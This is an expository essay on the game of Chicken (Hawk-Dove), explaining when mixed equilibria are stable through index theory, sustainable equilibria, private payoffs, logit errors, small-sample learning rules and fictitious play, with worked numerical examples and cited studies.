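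The determinant of D is the product of its two eigenvalues. If the equilibrium were stable, the eigenvalues would either both be negative or be a complex pair with negative real parts, and their product would be positive in both cases. Since the determinant is negative, the mixed equilibrium is unstable under every such rule, including the replicator dynamic, whose eigenvalues are −2 and +2. In one population there is only one deviation, so B is the number −9. Stability then requires D to be negative too, which is consistent with the sign of B.

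For equilibria without ties, the index is −1 if deviations grow in an odd number of independent directions and +1 if they grow in an even number. One population can deviate from the mix in only one independent direction, and that deviation shrinks, so the index is +1. Two populations can also move apart, and that deviation grows, so the index becomes −1.

### Making an equilibrium unique

Myerson came to the index from the opposite direction, while looking for a formal definition of his sustainable equilibria, those that could become cultural norms. No existing refinement satisfied him. Evolutionary stability, for example, gave the result he wanted in the battle of the sexes, but many games have no ESS. He ended his paper by conjecturing that the index determines which equilibria are sustainable. Govindan and colleagues report that he suggested somebody might develop a theory of the index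 for equilibria, apparently unaware that one already existed.

Josef Hofbauer formally defined the idea in 2003, using two principles. The first is that if a game has only one equilibrium, that equilibrium is sustainable. The second is that an equilibrium's sustainability should not depend on inferior replies to it, since a society that follows the norm has no use for them. An equilibrium is therefore sustainable if adding or deleting inferior replies can make it the game's only equilibrium.

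Hawk-Dove meets this definition. We follow a recipe from Govindan and colleagues and add one action for each player, X for Row and Y for Column.

| | Column plays Hawk | Column plays Dove | Column plays Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row plays Hawk** | 0, 0 | 15, 3 | 2, 1 |
| **Row plays Dove** | 3, 15 | 9, 9 | 0, 16 |
| **Row plays X** | 4, 0 | 10, 2 | 1, 1 |

At Hawk-Dove, X would earn Row 10 instead of 15, and Y would earn Column 1 instead of 3, so both new actions are worse replies. X earns Row 1 point more than Dove whatever Column does, so Row never plays Dove. Likewise, Y always earns Column 1 point more than Hawk, so Column never plays Hawk. Once those two actions are gone, Hawk always earns Row more than X, and Dove always earns Column more than Y, so Hawk-Dove is the only equilibrium left. Each new action would also earn 6 against the old mixed equilibrium, while Hawk and Dove earn 5,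 so that mix is no longer an equilibrium. Swapping the players' roles makes Dove-Hawk the unique equilibrium instead.

When the players have roles, adding actions that are inferior replies to the mixed equilibrium cannot make it the only equilibrium. Adding or removing inferior replies does not change an equilibrium's index, so the mixed equilibrium keeps its index of −1 from the original game. If it were the only equilibrium of the enlarged game, the sum rule would require its index to be +1. The new actions may eliminate Hawk-Dove and Dove-Hawk, but the enlarged game must still have another equilibrium besides the mixed one.

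The harder half of the conjecture is that every equilibrium with index +1 can be made unique. Von Schemde proved this for two players with a geometric construction in *A Geometric-Combinatorial Approach to Index and Stability in Bimatrix Games*, and published the result with von Stengel in 2008. The construction relies on each player's payoff being linear in the opponent's strategy, which fails with three or more players. Govindan and colleagues proved the result for any number of players.

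Their idea is easiest to see on the curve. Leaving the curve unchanged near the crossing close to 1 and lifting everything further left above the diagonal removes the other two crossings. The middle crossing cannot be isolated this way. The curve is below the diagonal just to the left of that crossing but must be on or above it at the left edge, so it must also meet the diagonal somewhere further left. In higher dimensions, the map can be altered to remove the other fixed points when their indices sum to zero, which happens exactly when the chosen equilibrium has index +1. The hard part of the proof is finding extra actions and payoffs that turn the altered map back into a game.

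For symmetric games, Balthasar similarly proved that a symmetric equilibrium has one-population index +1 if and only if adding actions can make it the only symmetric equilibrium. The mixed equilibrium of Chicken is already the only symmetric one, so it meets this condition without added actions. Myerson's rejection of the mixed equilibrium therefore holds for societies that can tell the two players apart, but where they cannot, the test favors the mixed equilibrium.

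### The case for a general principle

McLennan proposes that economists should expect to observe only equilibria with index +1, and calls this the index +1 principle. It combines the theorem with the empirical hypothesis that an isolated equilibrium will not keep recurring unless some natural adjustment process makes it stable. In games, "natural" means payoff-improving in the sense above. The hypothesis cannot follow from rationality alone, because fully rational players who understood a gradual adjustment process would try to exploit it instead of following it.

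He defends such a coarse test mainly on the grounds that social scientists seldom know how people adjust, whereas physicists and chemists have theories that specify how a system moves. Any reliable conclusion about stability should therefore hold for a wide class of adjustment rules. The index also does not depend on minor modelling choices. Every model of a conflict leaves out foolish actions that people could take, but including them does not change the index of an equilibrium to which they are inferior replies. If a complicated game has nearly the same payoffs as a simple one, the indices of its equilibria that correspond to a given equilibrium of the simple game add up to that equilibrium's index.

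McLennan also reviews experiments, none of which was designed to test the principle. The closest to Chicken is a study of competing firms by James Cox and Mark Walker (1998). One of its markets had two equilibria with index +1, in each of which a different firm was a monopolist and the other produced nothing, and a third with index −1, in which both firms produced. Members of two groups met at random for 30 periods, and play generally converged to an equilibrium, but never to the third one. McLennan warns that many other experiments are too short to show where play would settle. In a battle of the sexes experiment by Cox and colleagues, subjects were randomly rematched over 15 rounds, and play did not converge to a pure equilibrium. He regards 15 rounds as too few to conclude that it had settled at the mixed one.

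The principle also applies to markets, where it extends Paul Samuelson's older correspondence principle. If a good has three equilibrium prices, the middle one is typically unstable. When demand rises, the two stable prices rise but the unstable one falls. Samuelson used stability to rule out such perverse responses.

The odd responses of the mixed equilibrium in Chicken have the same source. If Column plans a probability of Hawk, Row replies to the plan, and Column then replies to Row, the graph of Column's final probability against the planned one jumps from 0 to 1 at 2/3. Raising Row's prize to 15 makes Row play Hawk against a wider range of plans, which moves the jump to 5/6. Between those values, Column's reply changes from Hawk to Dove, so the curve is lower there. Because the curve crosses the diagonal upward, lowering it moves the crossing to the right, and Column plays Hawk more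 often in the mixed equilibrium. In one population, the curve crosses the diagonal downward. Raising everybody's prize to 15 moves the drop in the curve from 2/3 to 5/6, which raises the curve between those values and moves the crossing up. The share of Hawks therefore rises with the prize, as one would expect.

Applying the principle to Chicken requires knowing whether the players have roles, because that determines which index to use. The two-player table does not show this. Someone who computed the indices from the table alone would reject the mixed equilibrium even for a single population, where it is stable.

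### Unstable equilibria with index +1

An index of +1 does not guarantee stability, because deviations may grow in two directions, or any other even number. McLennan's example is a coordination game with three actions, and Du uses a version in which each player gets 2 if the two choose the same action and 1 otherwise. It has seven equilibria:

| Equilibria | Number | Index of each |
|---|---|---|
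| Both players choose the same single action | 3 | +1 |
| Both players mix two actions equally | 3 | −1 |
| Both players mix all three actions equally | 1 | +1 |

The pure equilibria are strict, so each has index +1. An equilibrium that mixes two actions has index −1, as it would if the third action did not exist. The equilibrium that mixes all three must then have index +1 by the sum rule, and the determinant formula gives the same value, since the determinant is 4 and k is 3.

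This last equilibrium is unlikely to persist. In a single population, the average payoff is 1 plus the chance that two randomly chosen members play the same action, and it is lowest, at 4/3, when a third of the population plays each action. In this game, payoff-improving rules never lower the average payoff, so a population that starts anywhere else can never return to equal thirds. Deviations from equal thirds can grow in two independent directions, and their effects on the sign of the index cancel.

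Adding a third player to a game like Chicken can have a similar effect. McLennan discusses a family of games, due to Dieter Balkenborg and Dries Vermeulen, in which all players get 0 if they all choose the same action and 1 otherwise. With two players and two actions, this is Chicken without the conflict of interest, and the equilibrium in which both toss a coin has index −1. With three players and two actions, the coin-tossing equilibrium has index +1 but is still unstable, even though it satisfies several strict versions of strategic stability.

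Two unrelated games of Chicken are enough to produce the problem. Suppose two pairs of players, with assigned roles, play in separate rooms, and we treat both games as one game with four players. The index of a combined equilibrium is the product of the separate indices, so the equilibrium in which all four players mix has index (−1) × (−1) = +1. It therefore counts as sustainable, although the mixed equilibrium of each separate game does not. In the published version of their paper (2023), Govindan and colleagues point out that sustainable equilibria violate Mertens's axiom that unrelated games should have the same solutions whether analysed together or separately. They propose a stricter concept, strongly sustainable equilibrium, and show that such an equilibrium exists in every game whose equilibria all vary smoothly with the payoffs.

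Hofbauer suggested a dynamic counterpart to sustainability. He called an equilibrium learnable if it is asymptotically stable under at least one payoff-improving rule, and stated that in two-player games without coincidental ties, the learnable equilibria are exactly those with index +1. He never published a proof. Demichelis and Ritzberger's theorem implies that every learnable equilibrium has index +1. Du proves the converse for symmetric games played in one population. Since the indices sum to +1, every such game has at least one learnable equilibrium. Du's result isn't needed for Chicken played in one population, because the mixed equilibrium is asymptotically stable under the replicator dynamic and therefore learnable.

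Du's theorem fails to apply to the three-action coordination game only because the game's payoffs are exactly symmetrical. If the payoff from playing the first action against the second rises from 1 to 1.01, the equilibrium that mixes all three actions becomes learnable. Du's proof constructs a suitable rule by combining movement that follows the payoff differences with movement at right angles to them, which neither improves nor worsens the payoff. The sideways movement can bend the path back towards the equilibrium, but in this example it has to be more than 400 times as strong as the movement that follows payoffs. Such a rule satisfies the definition, but it is hard to imagine people adjusting in that way.

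## Random payoffs, noisy choices and small samples

The mixed equilibrium is unstable between two populations on the assumption that people can tell which action pays more and that more of them then adopt it. Real players differ in how much they like a fight, make errors, and often know only a few opponents, each of which makes behaviour partly random. A little randomness doesn't remove the instability, but large errors or very small samples can.

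### Private payoffs

John Harsanyi's purification theorem (1973) explains how players can look as if they randomize when none of them does. Suppose that each player in the running example gets a private bonus for playing Hawk, which is equally likely to be anywhere between −e and e points. Players know their own bonus but only the range of their opponents'. Against opponents who play Hawk with probability q, Hawk's advantage is 6 − 9q plus the bonus, so a player chooses Hawk if the bonus is above 9q − 6. The share of players who do so is

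R(q) = (e + 6 − 9q) / (2e),

or 0 or 1 if the formula gives a value outside that range. In a symmetric equilibrium this share equals the probability that players expect from each other. Setting R(p) = p gives

p = (e + 6) / (2e + 9).

If e is 1, players choose Hawk when their bonus is above −3/11, and the share who do so is 7/11, or 63.6 percent. As e shrinks to zero, the share tends to 6/9, the probability of Hawk in the mixed equilibrium. Harsanyi showed that the mixed equilibria of almost every game can be approximated in the same way, with small, independent bonuses.

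Everyone except a player exactly at the cut-off now strictly prefers one action, which answers the complaint that nobody has a reason to play the equilibrium mix. But these preferences are weak. When e is 0.1, the average player gains about 0.055 points by choosing the better action.

The equilibrium also assumes that players expect the right share of Hawks. To see what happens when the shares drift, let a few people at a time reconsider and choose the best reply given their own bonus. With separate populations of row and column players, the shares of Hawks then follow

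x′ = R(y) − x and y′ = R(x) − y.

The slope of R is −9/(2e). If both shares deviate from equilibrium by the same amount in opposite directions, the gap between them changes at the rate 9/(2e) − 1, so it grows whenever e is below 4.5.

| Largest bonus, e | Hawks in the symmetric equilibrium | Slope of R | Between two populations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 66.3% | −45 | unstable |
| 1 | 63.6% | −4.5 | unstable |
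| 4.5 | 58.3% | −1 | borderline |
| 6 | 57.1% | −0.75 | stable |

Smaller bonuses bring the equilibrium closer to Harsanyi's limit and make it less stable. When tastes hardly differ, nearly everyone is close to the cut-off, so a small surplus of Hawks in one population makes many players in the other switch to Dove. Purification therefore explains the randomness of the mixed equilibrium but does not make the equilibrium stable. In a single population, by contrast, the equilibrium is stable for every e.

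Bonuses large enough to stabilise mixing between two populations also change the game. At e = 4.5, one player in six has a bonus above 3 points and prefers Hawk even against an opponent who is certain to play Hawk, so for those players the game is no longer Chicken. Below e = 3, no player has this preference, and the game keeps its two pure equilibria, in which every row player plays Hawk and every column player yields, or the reverse. Between 3 and 4.5, one population plays only Hawk, and a few players in the other also always play Hawk.

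The odd response to a bigger prize disappears at the same threshold. Suppose again that the prize rises to 15 for row players and stays at 12 for column players. With e = 1, the symmetric equilibrium shifts the wrong way, with the share of Hawks falling from 63.6 to 59.7 percent among row players and rising to 81.2 percent among column players. With e = 6, it shifts as one would expect, with the share rising from 57.1 to 85.7 percent among row players and falling to 35.7 percent among column players. This is consistent with Samuelson's correspondence principle, since only the second equilibrium is stable.

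### Noisy choices

Players may also make errors. A smoothed best reply is a choice rule under which better actions are likelier but not certain. In its most common form, called logit, the probability of Hawk against opponents who play Hawk with probability q is

1 / (1 + exp(−λ(6 − 9q))).

λ measures the precision of choice. When λ is zero, players choose each action with equal probability, and as λ grows, the rule approaches an exact best reply. Each point of advantage multiplies the odds of choosing an action by exp(λ). The same formula describes players who make no errors but whose private bonuses follow a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve, so the randomness can be interpreted as either errors or variation in private bonuses.

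Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey (1995) defined a quantal response equilibrium as an outcome in which everybody's choice probabilities are smoothed best replies to everybody else's. In the running example, a symmetric one must satisfy

ln(p / (1 − p)) = λ(6 − 9p).

The slope of the logit reply at this point is −9λp(1 − p). As with private bonuses, two populations move apart when the slope is steeper than −1, so the precision at which the symmetric equilibrium loses stability satisfies

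9λp(1 − p) = 1.

Using the second equation to eliminate λ from the first leaves

ln(p / (1 − p)) = (6 − 9p) / (9p(1 − p)).

The solution is p ≈ 0.584, and the critical precision is λ ≈ 0.457. When λ is below this value, the symmetric equilibrium is the only one, and two populations converge to it. Above it, two asymmetric equilibria branch off, and the populations converge to one of these instead.

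| Precision, λ | Hawks in the symmetric equilibrium | Hawks in the asymmetric equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 56.7% | none exist |
| 0.5 | 58.8% | 81% and 34% |
| 1 | 61.5% | 99.6% and 4.9% |

The symmetric equilibrium has index +1 while it is the only equilibrium. At the fork its index becomes −1 and two new equilibria appear with index +1 each, so the sum is still +1. The symmetric equilibrium's stability below the fork does not contradict the theorem about negative indices, because players who err this much are not at a Nash equilibrium and do not always move towards higher payoffs.

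At the critical precision, players facing an opponent who is certain to yield mistakenly choose Dove 6 percent of the time, losing 6 points each time. Against an opponent who is certain to stand firm, they mistakenly choose Hawk 20 percent of the time, losing 3 points each time.

Following the symmetric equilibrium from zero to perfect precision selects one Nash equilibrium, the mixed one. The path starts at 50 percent Hawks, passes the fork at 58.4 percent and tends to two thirds. Beyond the fork, however, it runs through states that two populations would leave. The selection also depends on exact symmetry, as it does in Harsanyi and Selten's tracing procedure. If the prize is worth 12.1 to Row and 12 to Column, the path has no fork. Row plays Hawk more often from the start, and the path bends smoothly towards the pure equilibrium in which Row plays Hawk. Learning models with vanishing noise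 raise the related problem of whether players follow such a path.

Benndorf and Martínez-Martínez (2017), in *Perturbed Best Response Dynamics in a Hawk–Dove Game*, compared logit behaviour with an experiment that used exactly these payoffs. As before, κ is the fraction of each subject's payoff that came from the other group. With noise, a κ just above one half is no longer enough to separate the groups, because opposite deviations grow only if

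9λp(1 − p) × (2κ − 1) > 1.

The data fit both of the model's qualitative predictions. When subjects' payoffs came mainly from their own group, 58.3 percent played Hawk on average, which is more than half but less than the equilibrium share of two thirds. At κ = 0.6, the shares of Hawks in the two groups differed by 29 percentage points on average, compared with 83 in the noiseless theory.

No single precision fits the size of both effects well. The best overall fit was λ = 2.51, at which the groups should begin to separate at κ ≈ 0.596, just below the value tested. But that precision implies 64.1 percent Hawks where the groups do not separate. To get 58.3 percent from errors alone, λ would have to be about 0.445. That is below the critical precision, so two groups that met only each other should have kept mixing, but the subjects specialised. The shortage of Hawks probably also has another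 cause, such as dislike of risk. When Benndorf and Martínez-Martínez fitted the six sessions separately, precision ranged from 0.85 to 3.21, always above the critical value.

### Seeing a few opponents

Logit players err at random, but they respond to the true expected payoffs. Arigapudi and colleagues consider people who must judge those payoffs from a small sample. In their model, members of each population leave at a constant rate, and newcomers choose an action once and keep it. Under *action sampling*, a newcomer knows the payoff table, observes the actions of k random members of the other population, and plays the best reply to that sample. Under *payoff sampling*, a newcomer tries each action k times against fresh opponents and adopts the one with the higher average payoff.

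In the running example, Hawk is the better reply if fewer than two thirds of the sample are Hawks. Under action sampling with k = 2, a newcomer therefore plays Dove only after seeing two Hawks. If a share q of the other population are Hawks, the share of newcomers who play Hawk is 1 − q². A symmetric state, in which both populations have the same share p of Hawks, can be at rest only if p = 1 − p², which gives p ≈ 0.618. The slope of 1 − q² at that point is −2p, or about −1.24. Because this is steeper than −1, the populations move apart and end at a pure equilibrium.

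Arigapudi and colleagues prove that the same happens in every game of Chicken when all newcomers observe the same number of opponents, provided that number is at least two. As the share of Hawks they face rises from 0 to 1, the share of newcomers who play Hawk falls from 1 to 0, so the average slope is −1. The fall is steepest at a single point, which may be at either end or in between, and becomes more gradual away from it. The symmetric rest point is close enough to this point that the slope at the rest point is steeper than −1.

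With a sample of one, newcomers do the opposite of what they saw, so the response is a straight line with slope −1. Any pair of shares that add up to 100 percent is a rest point, and the populations have no tendency to return to a particular pair or move away from it.

Differences in sample size can make mixing stable. Suppose that 60 percent of newcomers in each population see one opponent and the other 40 percent know the true shares. If fewer than two thirds of opponents are Hawks, all the well-informed newcomers choose Hawk, so a symmetric rest point satisfies

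p = 0.6(1 − p) + 0.4,

which gives p = 0.625. If the share of Hawks among column players then rises to 63.5 percent, the share among new row players falls by only 0.6 points. The well-informed ones do not react, because 63.5 percent is still below two thirds. Deviations in opposite directions therefore shrink, and 62.5 percent is a stable state for both populations. The pure equilibria are stable too, so the outcome depends on the starting point.

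Well-informed players usually destabilise mixing because they all switch at the same threshold. At the mixed equilibrium they would be indifferent, so the smallest deviation would move them all. In this case, the poorly informed players keep the populations away from that threshold and react too weakly to drive the populations apart.

Arigapudi and colleagues give an example of a lopsided game, with V/C at 0.95, in which 30 percent of newcomers see two opponents and 70 percent see fifty. The populations converge to a symmetric mix from about 88 percent of possible starting points.

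The pure equilibria can also lose their stability. Near one of them, almost all newcomers see only the usual action, and a few see one exception. The populations leave the equilibrium if these exceptions produce more new deviators than there were before. Very small samples make this departure easier because one exception is enough to change a newcomer's choice. Somewhat larger samples also make it easier, up to a limit, because they are more likely to contain an exception.

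Under action sampling, better information can destabilise the pure equilibria. When V/C is 1/4 and 75 percent of newcomers see one opponent, the pure equilibria are stable if the other 25 percent see two opponents. If that 25 percent see three instead, both pure equilibria become unstable and almost every starting point leads to symmetric mixing. Action sampling destabilises the pure equilibria only if many newcomers have a sample of one, some have larger samples, and V/C is far enough from one half.

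Arigapudi, Heller and Schreiber's later paper, *Heterogeneous Noise and Stable Miscoordination* (2023), extends the analysis to coordination games in general, including Chicken after the usual relabelling. It reports a similar contrast for logit errors. Stable mixing requires implausibly noisy choices if everyone is equally precise, but moderate noise can be enough if some people are more precise than others.

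Under one of its theorems, giving half of each population much larger samples produces a stable state with at least 50 percent miscoordination, provided the two players' preferred outcomes are far enough apart. In Chicken, miscoordination means that both players choose the same action, so it includes two Doves sharing the prize. In the paper's illustration, half the newcomers see three opponents and half see a thousand. In the equivalent Chicken game, where V/C = 1/21, about 23 percent of each population play Hawk, compared with 5 percent in the mixed equilibrium. Miscoordination is 65 percent, but meetings between two Doves account for 59 percentage points of this and crashes for only 5. The theorem therefore makes mixing look more wasteful than it is in such a game, although crashes are still over twenty times as common as in the mixed equilibrium.

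### Trying each action twice

Payoff sampling stabilises mixing more easily, even when all newcomers have the same sample size. In the running example with k = 2, a newcomer tries Hawk against two opponents and Dove against two others. Dove earns a total of 18 points if both opponents yield, 12 if one does and 6 if neither does. Hawk's total compares with these as follows.

| Opponents in the two Hawk trials | Hawk's total | Newcomer's choice |
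|---|---|---|
| Two Doves | 30 | Hawk |
| One Dove, one Hawk | 15 | Hawk, unless both Dove trials met Doves |
| Two Hawks | 0 | Dove |

There are no ties. If a share q of the other population are Hawks, the share of newcomers who choose Hawk is therefore

w(q) = (1 − q)² + 2q(1 − q)[1 − (1 − q)²].

The first term is the probability that both Hawk trials meet Doves. The second is the probability that one Hawk trial meets a Dove and the other a Hawk, times the probability that at least one Dove trial meets a Hawk. Setting w(p) = p gives p ≈ 0.579, which Arigapudi and colleagues also report. The slope of w at this point is −0.69. If the populations deviate in opposite directions, the gap between them shrinks at the rate 1 − 0.69 = 0.31, so the symmetric mix is asymptotically stable.

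The pure equilibria are unstable. Suppose 99 percent of row players are Hawks and 99 percent of column players are Doves. About 2 percent of new row players meet a Hawk in one of their Hawk trials. They earn 15 from Hawk and 18 from Dove, so they choose Dove. About 2 percent of new column players meet a Dove in one of their Hawk trials. They earn 15 from Hawk and 6 from Dove, so they choose Hawk. A 1 percent share of deviators in each population therefore produces about 2 percent among newcomers to the other, and the deviation keeps growing. The only rest point inside the square is 57.9 percent Hawks in both populations, so every starting point except the two pure equilibria leads there.

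This could not happen if the better-paid action always became more common. When 1 percent of opponents deviate, Hawk earns row players 14.85 points on average and Dove 8.94, but Hawk still becomes less common among them. Newcomers try Hawk only twice, so a single meeting with a deviator makes up half of a newcomer's evidence about Hawk. At the symmetric mix, Hawk averages about 6.3 points and Dove 5.5, yet the share of Hawks does not change. Hawk's higher average comes from large wins, while newcomers choose according to how often Hawk comes out ahead in a short trial. A third of them meet a Hawk in both of their Hawk trials and reject Hawk as a result.

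All players also do slightly better in this state than in the mixed equilibrium. They average about 6 points instead of 5, because a third of meetings end in a crash instead of four ninths. No one is aiming for this outcome, and any single player would gain by switching permanently to Hawk.

In *Stability for Best Experienced Payoff Dynamics*, Sandholm, Izquierdo and Izquierdo (2019) show that in other games, strict equilibria need not be stable under payoff sampling, and people may keep using an action that is worse whatever others do. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defection always gives a higher payoff, but Arigapudi, Heller and Milchtaich (2021), in *Instability of Defection in the Prisoner’s Dilemma Under Best Experienced Payoff Dynamics*, find that cooperation can persist at between 28 and 50 percent if people try each action more than once and the gain from defecting is not too large.

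Under payoff sampling, a newcomer compares two independent samples, so the response curve has a different shape than under action sampling. For k = 2, its slope is −2 at both ends and flatter than −1 in the middle. The populations therefore move away from the pure equilibria, where the curve is steep, and can settle at a mix, where it is flatter.

### Which sample sizes and payoffs

With three or four trials of each action, Hawk and Dove can earn the same total in the running example. For example, three Hawk trials with one success earn 15 points, and so do three Dove trials against one Dove and two Hawks. Whether the mix is stable then depends on what newcomers do after a tie.

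| Trials of each action | After a tie, newcomers play | Hawks in the symmetric mix | Slope | Mix is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | no ties occur | 57.9% | −0.69 | stable |
| 3 | Hawk | 62.0% | −0.62 | stable |
| 3 | Dove | 52.2% | −1.08 | unstable |
| 4 | Hawk | 58.2% | −1.22 | unstable |
| 4 | Dove | 54.9% | −0.78 | stable |

The pure equilibria are stable in this game when newcomers try each strategy at least three times. Near the equilibrium in which row players stand firm, a row newcomer who crashes in one of three Hawk trials earns 30 points from Hawk and 27 from Dove, and so still chooses Hawk. A column newcomer who meets one Dove in three Hawk trials earns 15 from Hawk and 9 from Dove, and so still switches to Hawk. But a deviation can keep growing only if a single surprise changes newcomers' choices in both populations, and it no longer does so among row newcomers. Two populations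 may therefore settle on mixing or on a convention, depending on where they start.

If newcomers differ, the pure equilibria stay unstable as long as enough of them rely on very small samples. Suppose a fraction *a* of each population tries each action twice and the rest have large samples. Only the first group reacts to a single unexpected action by an opponent, so a deviation in one population is multiplied by 2*a* in the other. The pure equilibria are unstable when *a* is above one half.

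When the prize is close to the cost of a fight, the symmetric mix is stable for a wider range of sample sizes. If V/C is above 1 − 1/k, a newcomer plays Hawk when its Hawk trials met more than half as many Doves as its Dove trials did. Arigapudi and colleagues show that under this rule, if everyone has the same sample size, the mix is stable for sizes from 2 to 19 and unstable at 20. It is also stable for any mixture of sample sizes up to five, as long as not everyone has a sample of one and V/C is above 1 − 1/k for the largest size present. The threshold for V/C rises quickly, from 1/2 for two trials to 4/5 for five and 18/19 for nineteen. As k grows while V/C stays fixed, newcomers' estimates become accurate and the usual instability returns.

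To cover the cases between these results, they also ran numerical calculations for 360 combinations of V/C and sample sizes. Under action sampling, the populations went to a pure equilibrium in 90 percent of cases and to the symmetric mix in 10 percent. Under payoff sampling, about half the cases led to pure equilibria and about 40 percent to the symmetric mix. In the rest, the populations either settled on an asymmetric mix or could reach more than one kind of state. These percentages are for the cases they chose, many of which have small samples or extreme payoffs. *Stable Mixing in Hawk–Dove Games under Best Experienced Payoff Dynamics* (Arigapudi and Heller, 2025) also finds both pure and mixed outcomes under payoff sampling, and in some games the outcome depends on the starting point.

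It is uncertain whether real people's samples are small enough. The 2023 paper by Arigapudi and colleagues cites a reanalysis of experiments on other two-player games, in which samples of 3 to 12 fitted behaviour best. Samples of that size would usually lead to conventions under action sampling, but mixing can still be stable under payoff sampling if V/C is high. Many badly informed people choose the worse action, so they might be expected to disappear or learn to collect more evidence. The paper suggests that they persist because newcomers, such as first-time house buyers, keep arriving and because people commonly overrate small samples.

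It cites, as possible evidence from markets, a finding that bargaining failed in about 35 percent of wholesale used-car auctions in which the highest bid was below the seller's reserve price. This is consistent with stable mixing, but bargaining can also fail because buyers and sellers don't know each other's valuations. The study's author, Bradley Larsen, thought that such private information explained only a small part of the loss.

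The predicted outcome also depends on the time scale. The sampling models describe very large populations in which everyone follows the rule exactly. *Memory Retrieval and Harshness of Conflict in the Hawk-Dove Game* (Bilancini, Boncinelli and colleagues, 2021) belongs to a different tradition, which models the very long-run behavior of finite populations whose members sample past play and occasionally make mistakes. When samples are large, these populations spend most of their time in a pure convention.

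Arigapudi and colleagues predict that if subjects saw only what their own opponent did, two populations would be likely to keep mixing when V/C is high enough. A laboratory test would need to limit subjects to that information. Oprea and colleagues and Benndorf and colleagues showed their subjects the current payoff of each action against the whole population, which makes it easy to move towards the better one.

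## Two players who learn from repeated play

In the sampling models, populations can keep mixing because many of their members know very little. When the same row player and column player meet in every round, know their own payoffs and see all of each other's moves, each has much better evidence about the opponent than a newcomer with two observations. Yet under most learning rules that theorists have studied, the two do not learn to play the mixed equilibrium, although the record of their play can look as if they had.

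Players who follow these rules are short-sighted. They try to do well against the opponent's present behaviour and ignore how their choice today may affect the opponent tomorrow.

### Fictitious play

George Brown proposed fictitious play in 1951 as a way to compute the solutions of games. Each player assumes that the opponent plays Hawk with some fixed probability, estimates that probability from the opponent's past choices, and plays the best reply to the estimate. In the running example, the best reply switches from Hawk to Dove as the estimate rises past 2/3.

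Each player needs a starting belief, so in this example both begin as if they had already seen one round in which the opponent was half Hawk and half Dove. Each then estimates a 50 percent chance that the other will play Hawk, so both play Hawk and crash. Each has now counted one and a half Hawks in two rounds, or 75 percent, so both play Dove in the next round.

| Round | Each player's estimate | Both players choose | Each earns |
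|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | Hawk | 0 |
| 2 | 75% | Dove | 9 |
| 3 | 50% | Hawk | 0 |
| 4 | 62.5% | Hawk | 0 |
| 5 | 70% | Dove | 9 |
| 6 | 58.3% | Hawk | 0 |
| 7 | 64.3% | Hawk | 0 |
| 8 | 68.8% | Dove | 9 |

From the third round on, both players repeat Hawk, Hawk, Dove forever. The share of rounds in which each plays Hawk and the estimates both tend to 2/3, the probability of Hawk in the mixed equilibrium. But each player earns 9 points every three rounds, an average of 3 per round compared with 5 in the equilibrium. Either player could have guaranteed an average of 3 by always playing Dove.

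The difference arises because the two players here always make the same choice as each other in a given round. In the mixed equilibrium they randomize independently, so in many rounds one stands firm while the other yields.

| | Both Hawk | One Hawk, one Dove | Both Dove | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed equilibrium | 4/9 | 4/9 | 1/9 | 5 |
| Fictitious play from equal beliefs | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 3 |

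In fictitious play, players track only the totals of each other's past moves. Each player therefore estimates correctly how often the other plays Hawk but mispredicts when, because neither notices a pattern that is obvious from the last six rounds.

Convergence of averages is therefore a much weaker result than convergence of behaviour. Hart and Mas-Colell (2006) study both in *Stochastic uncoupled dynamics and Nash equilibrium*, calling them long-run frequency and period-by-period behaviour. Julia Robinson's classic 1951 theorem about fictitious play concerns averages in games where one side's gain is the other's loss. The average is useful in those games because the equilibrium mix guarantees the equilibrium payoff. Knowing that the frequencies are right is less useful in Chicken, where the mix does not guarantee that payoff.

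The lockstep also depends on similar beliefs. Suppose that Row starts with an estimate of 10 percent and Column still starts with 50. They crash in the first round. Row's estimate rises to 55 percent and Column's to 75, so Row plays Hawk again and Column yields. Row's estimate then falls to 37 percent while Column's rises to 83, and Row takes the prize in every later round. The player whose estimate passes 2/3 first yields, and each later round moves both estimates further from 2/3, so neither player switches.

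The players can start with different beliefs and still switch in the same rounds and keep crashing, as they do if Row starts at 40 percent instead of 10. But a single mistake by either player, in any round, leads them to a pure equilibrium within two rounds. A player who yielded by mistake keeps yielding, and one who stood firm by mistake keeps winning.

Players can also truly mix, at least for a while, if their payoffs vary from round to round. Fudenberg and Kreps (1992), in *Learning Mixed Equilibria*, restated the question of convergence to a mixed equilibrium in terms of Harsanyi's games with small private disturbances. Suppose each player in the running example gets a new private bonus for Hawk in every round, anywhere between −1 and 1 point. If their estimates are equal and accurate, each plays Hawk with probability 7/11, and their choices are independent because the bonuses are, so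 the players no longer move in lockstep. The estimates follow the same equations as two populations with private bonuses, except that the logarithm of the number of rounds takes the place of time, because each new round changes a long record less than a short one. A small gap between the two estimates grows about elevenfold whenever the number of rounds doubles, so the players still drift towards a pure equilibrium.

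### Why nothing pulls a player back

The trouble is not peculiar to fictitious play. If Row plays Hawk with probability x and Column with probability y, Row's expected payoff is

(9 − 6y) + x(6 − 9y).

For any given y, Row's expected payoff is a straight line in x. Its slope, 6 − 9y, determines which direction of change benefits Row and by how much, and it does not depend on x. If Row has drifted to 70 percent while Column is still at 2/3, the slope is zero, so Row gains nothing by going back. Row has an incentive to correct the drift only if Column's probability changes.

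Write u and v again for the players' deviations from 2/3, and let each probability change at a speed equal to the slope of that player's payoff. Then u′ = −9v and v′ = −9u, and the matrix of these equations is the one from the index argument,

(0, −9; −9, 0).

The diagonal entries, which give the effect of each player's deviation on that player's own movement, are both zero. Their sum, the trace, equals the sum of the eigenvalues, so the eigenvalues also sum to zero. Players return to an equilibrium at an exponential rate only if every eigenvalue has a negative real part, which is impossible when the eigenvalues sum to zero.

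When the trace is zero, a small patch of starting points around the equilibrium keeps its area as the players learn. The patch may rotate, or stretch in one direction while it narrows in another, but it cannot shrink in every direction.

The argument applies to any finite game, with any number of players and actions, because each player's expected payoff is linear in that player's own mix. Crawford (1985), in *Learning behavior and mixed-strategy Nash equilibria*, examined players who gradually shift probability towards actions that pay more, and found all mixed equilibria unstable. A zero trace still allows play to circle the equilibrium, as in matching pennies, where both eigenvalues are imaginary. But if the players move in discrete steps along the slope of their payoffs, each step follows a tangent to the circle and ends slightly further out, so they spiral away.

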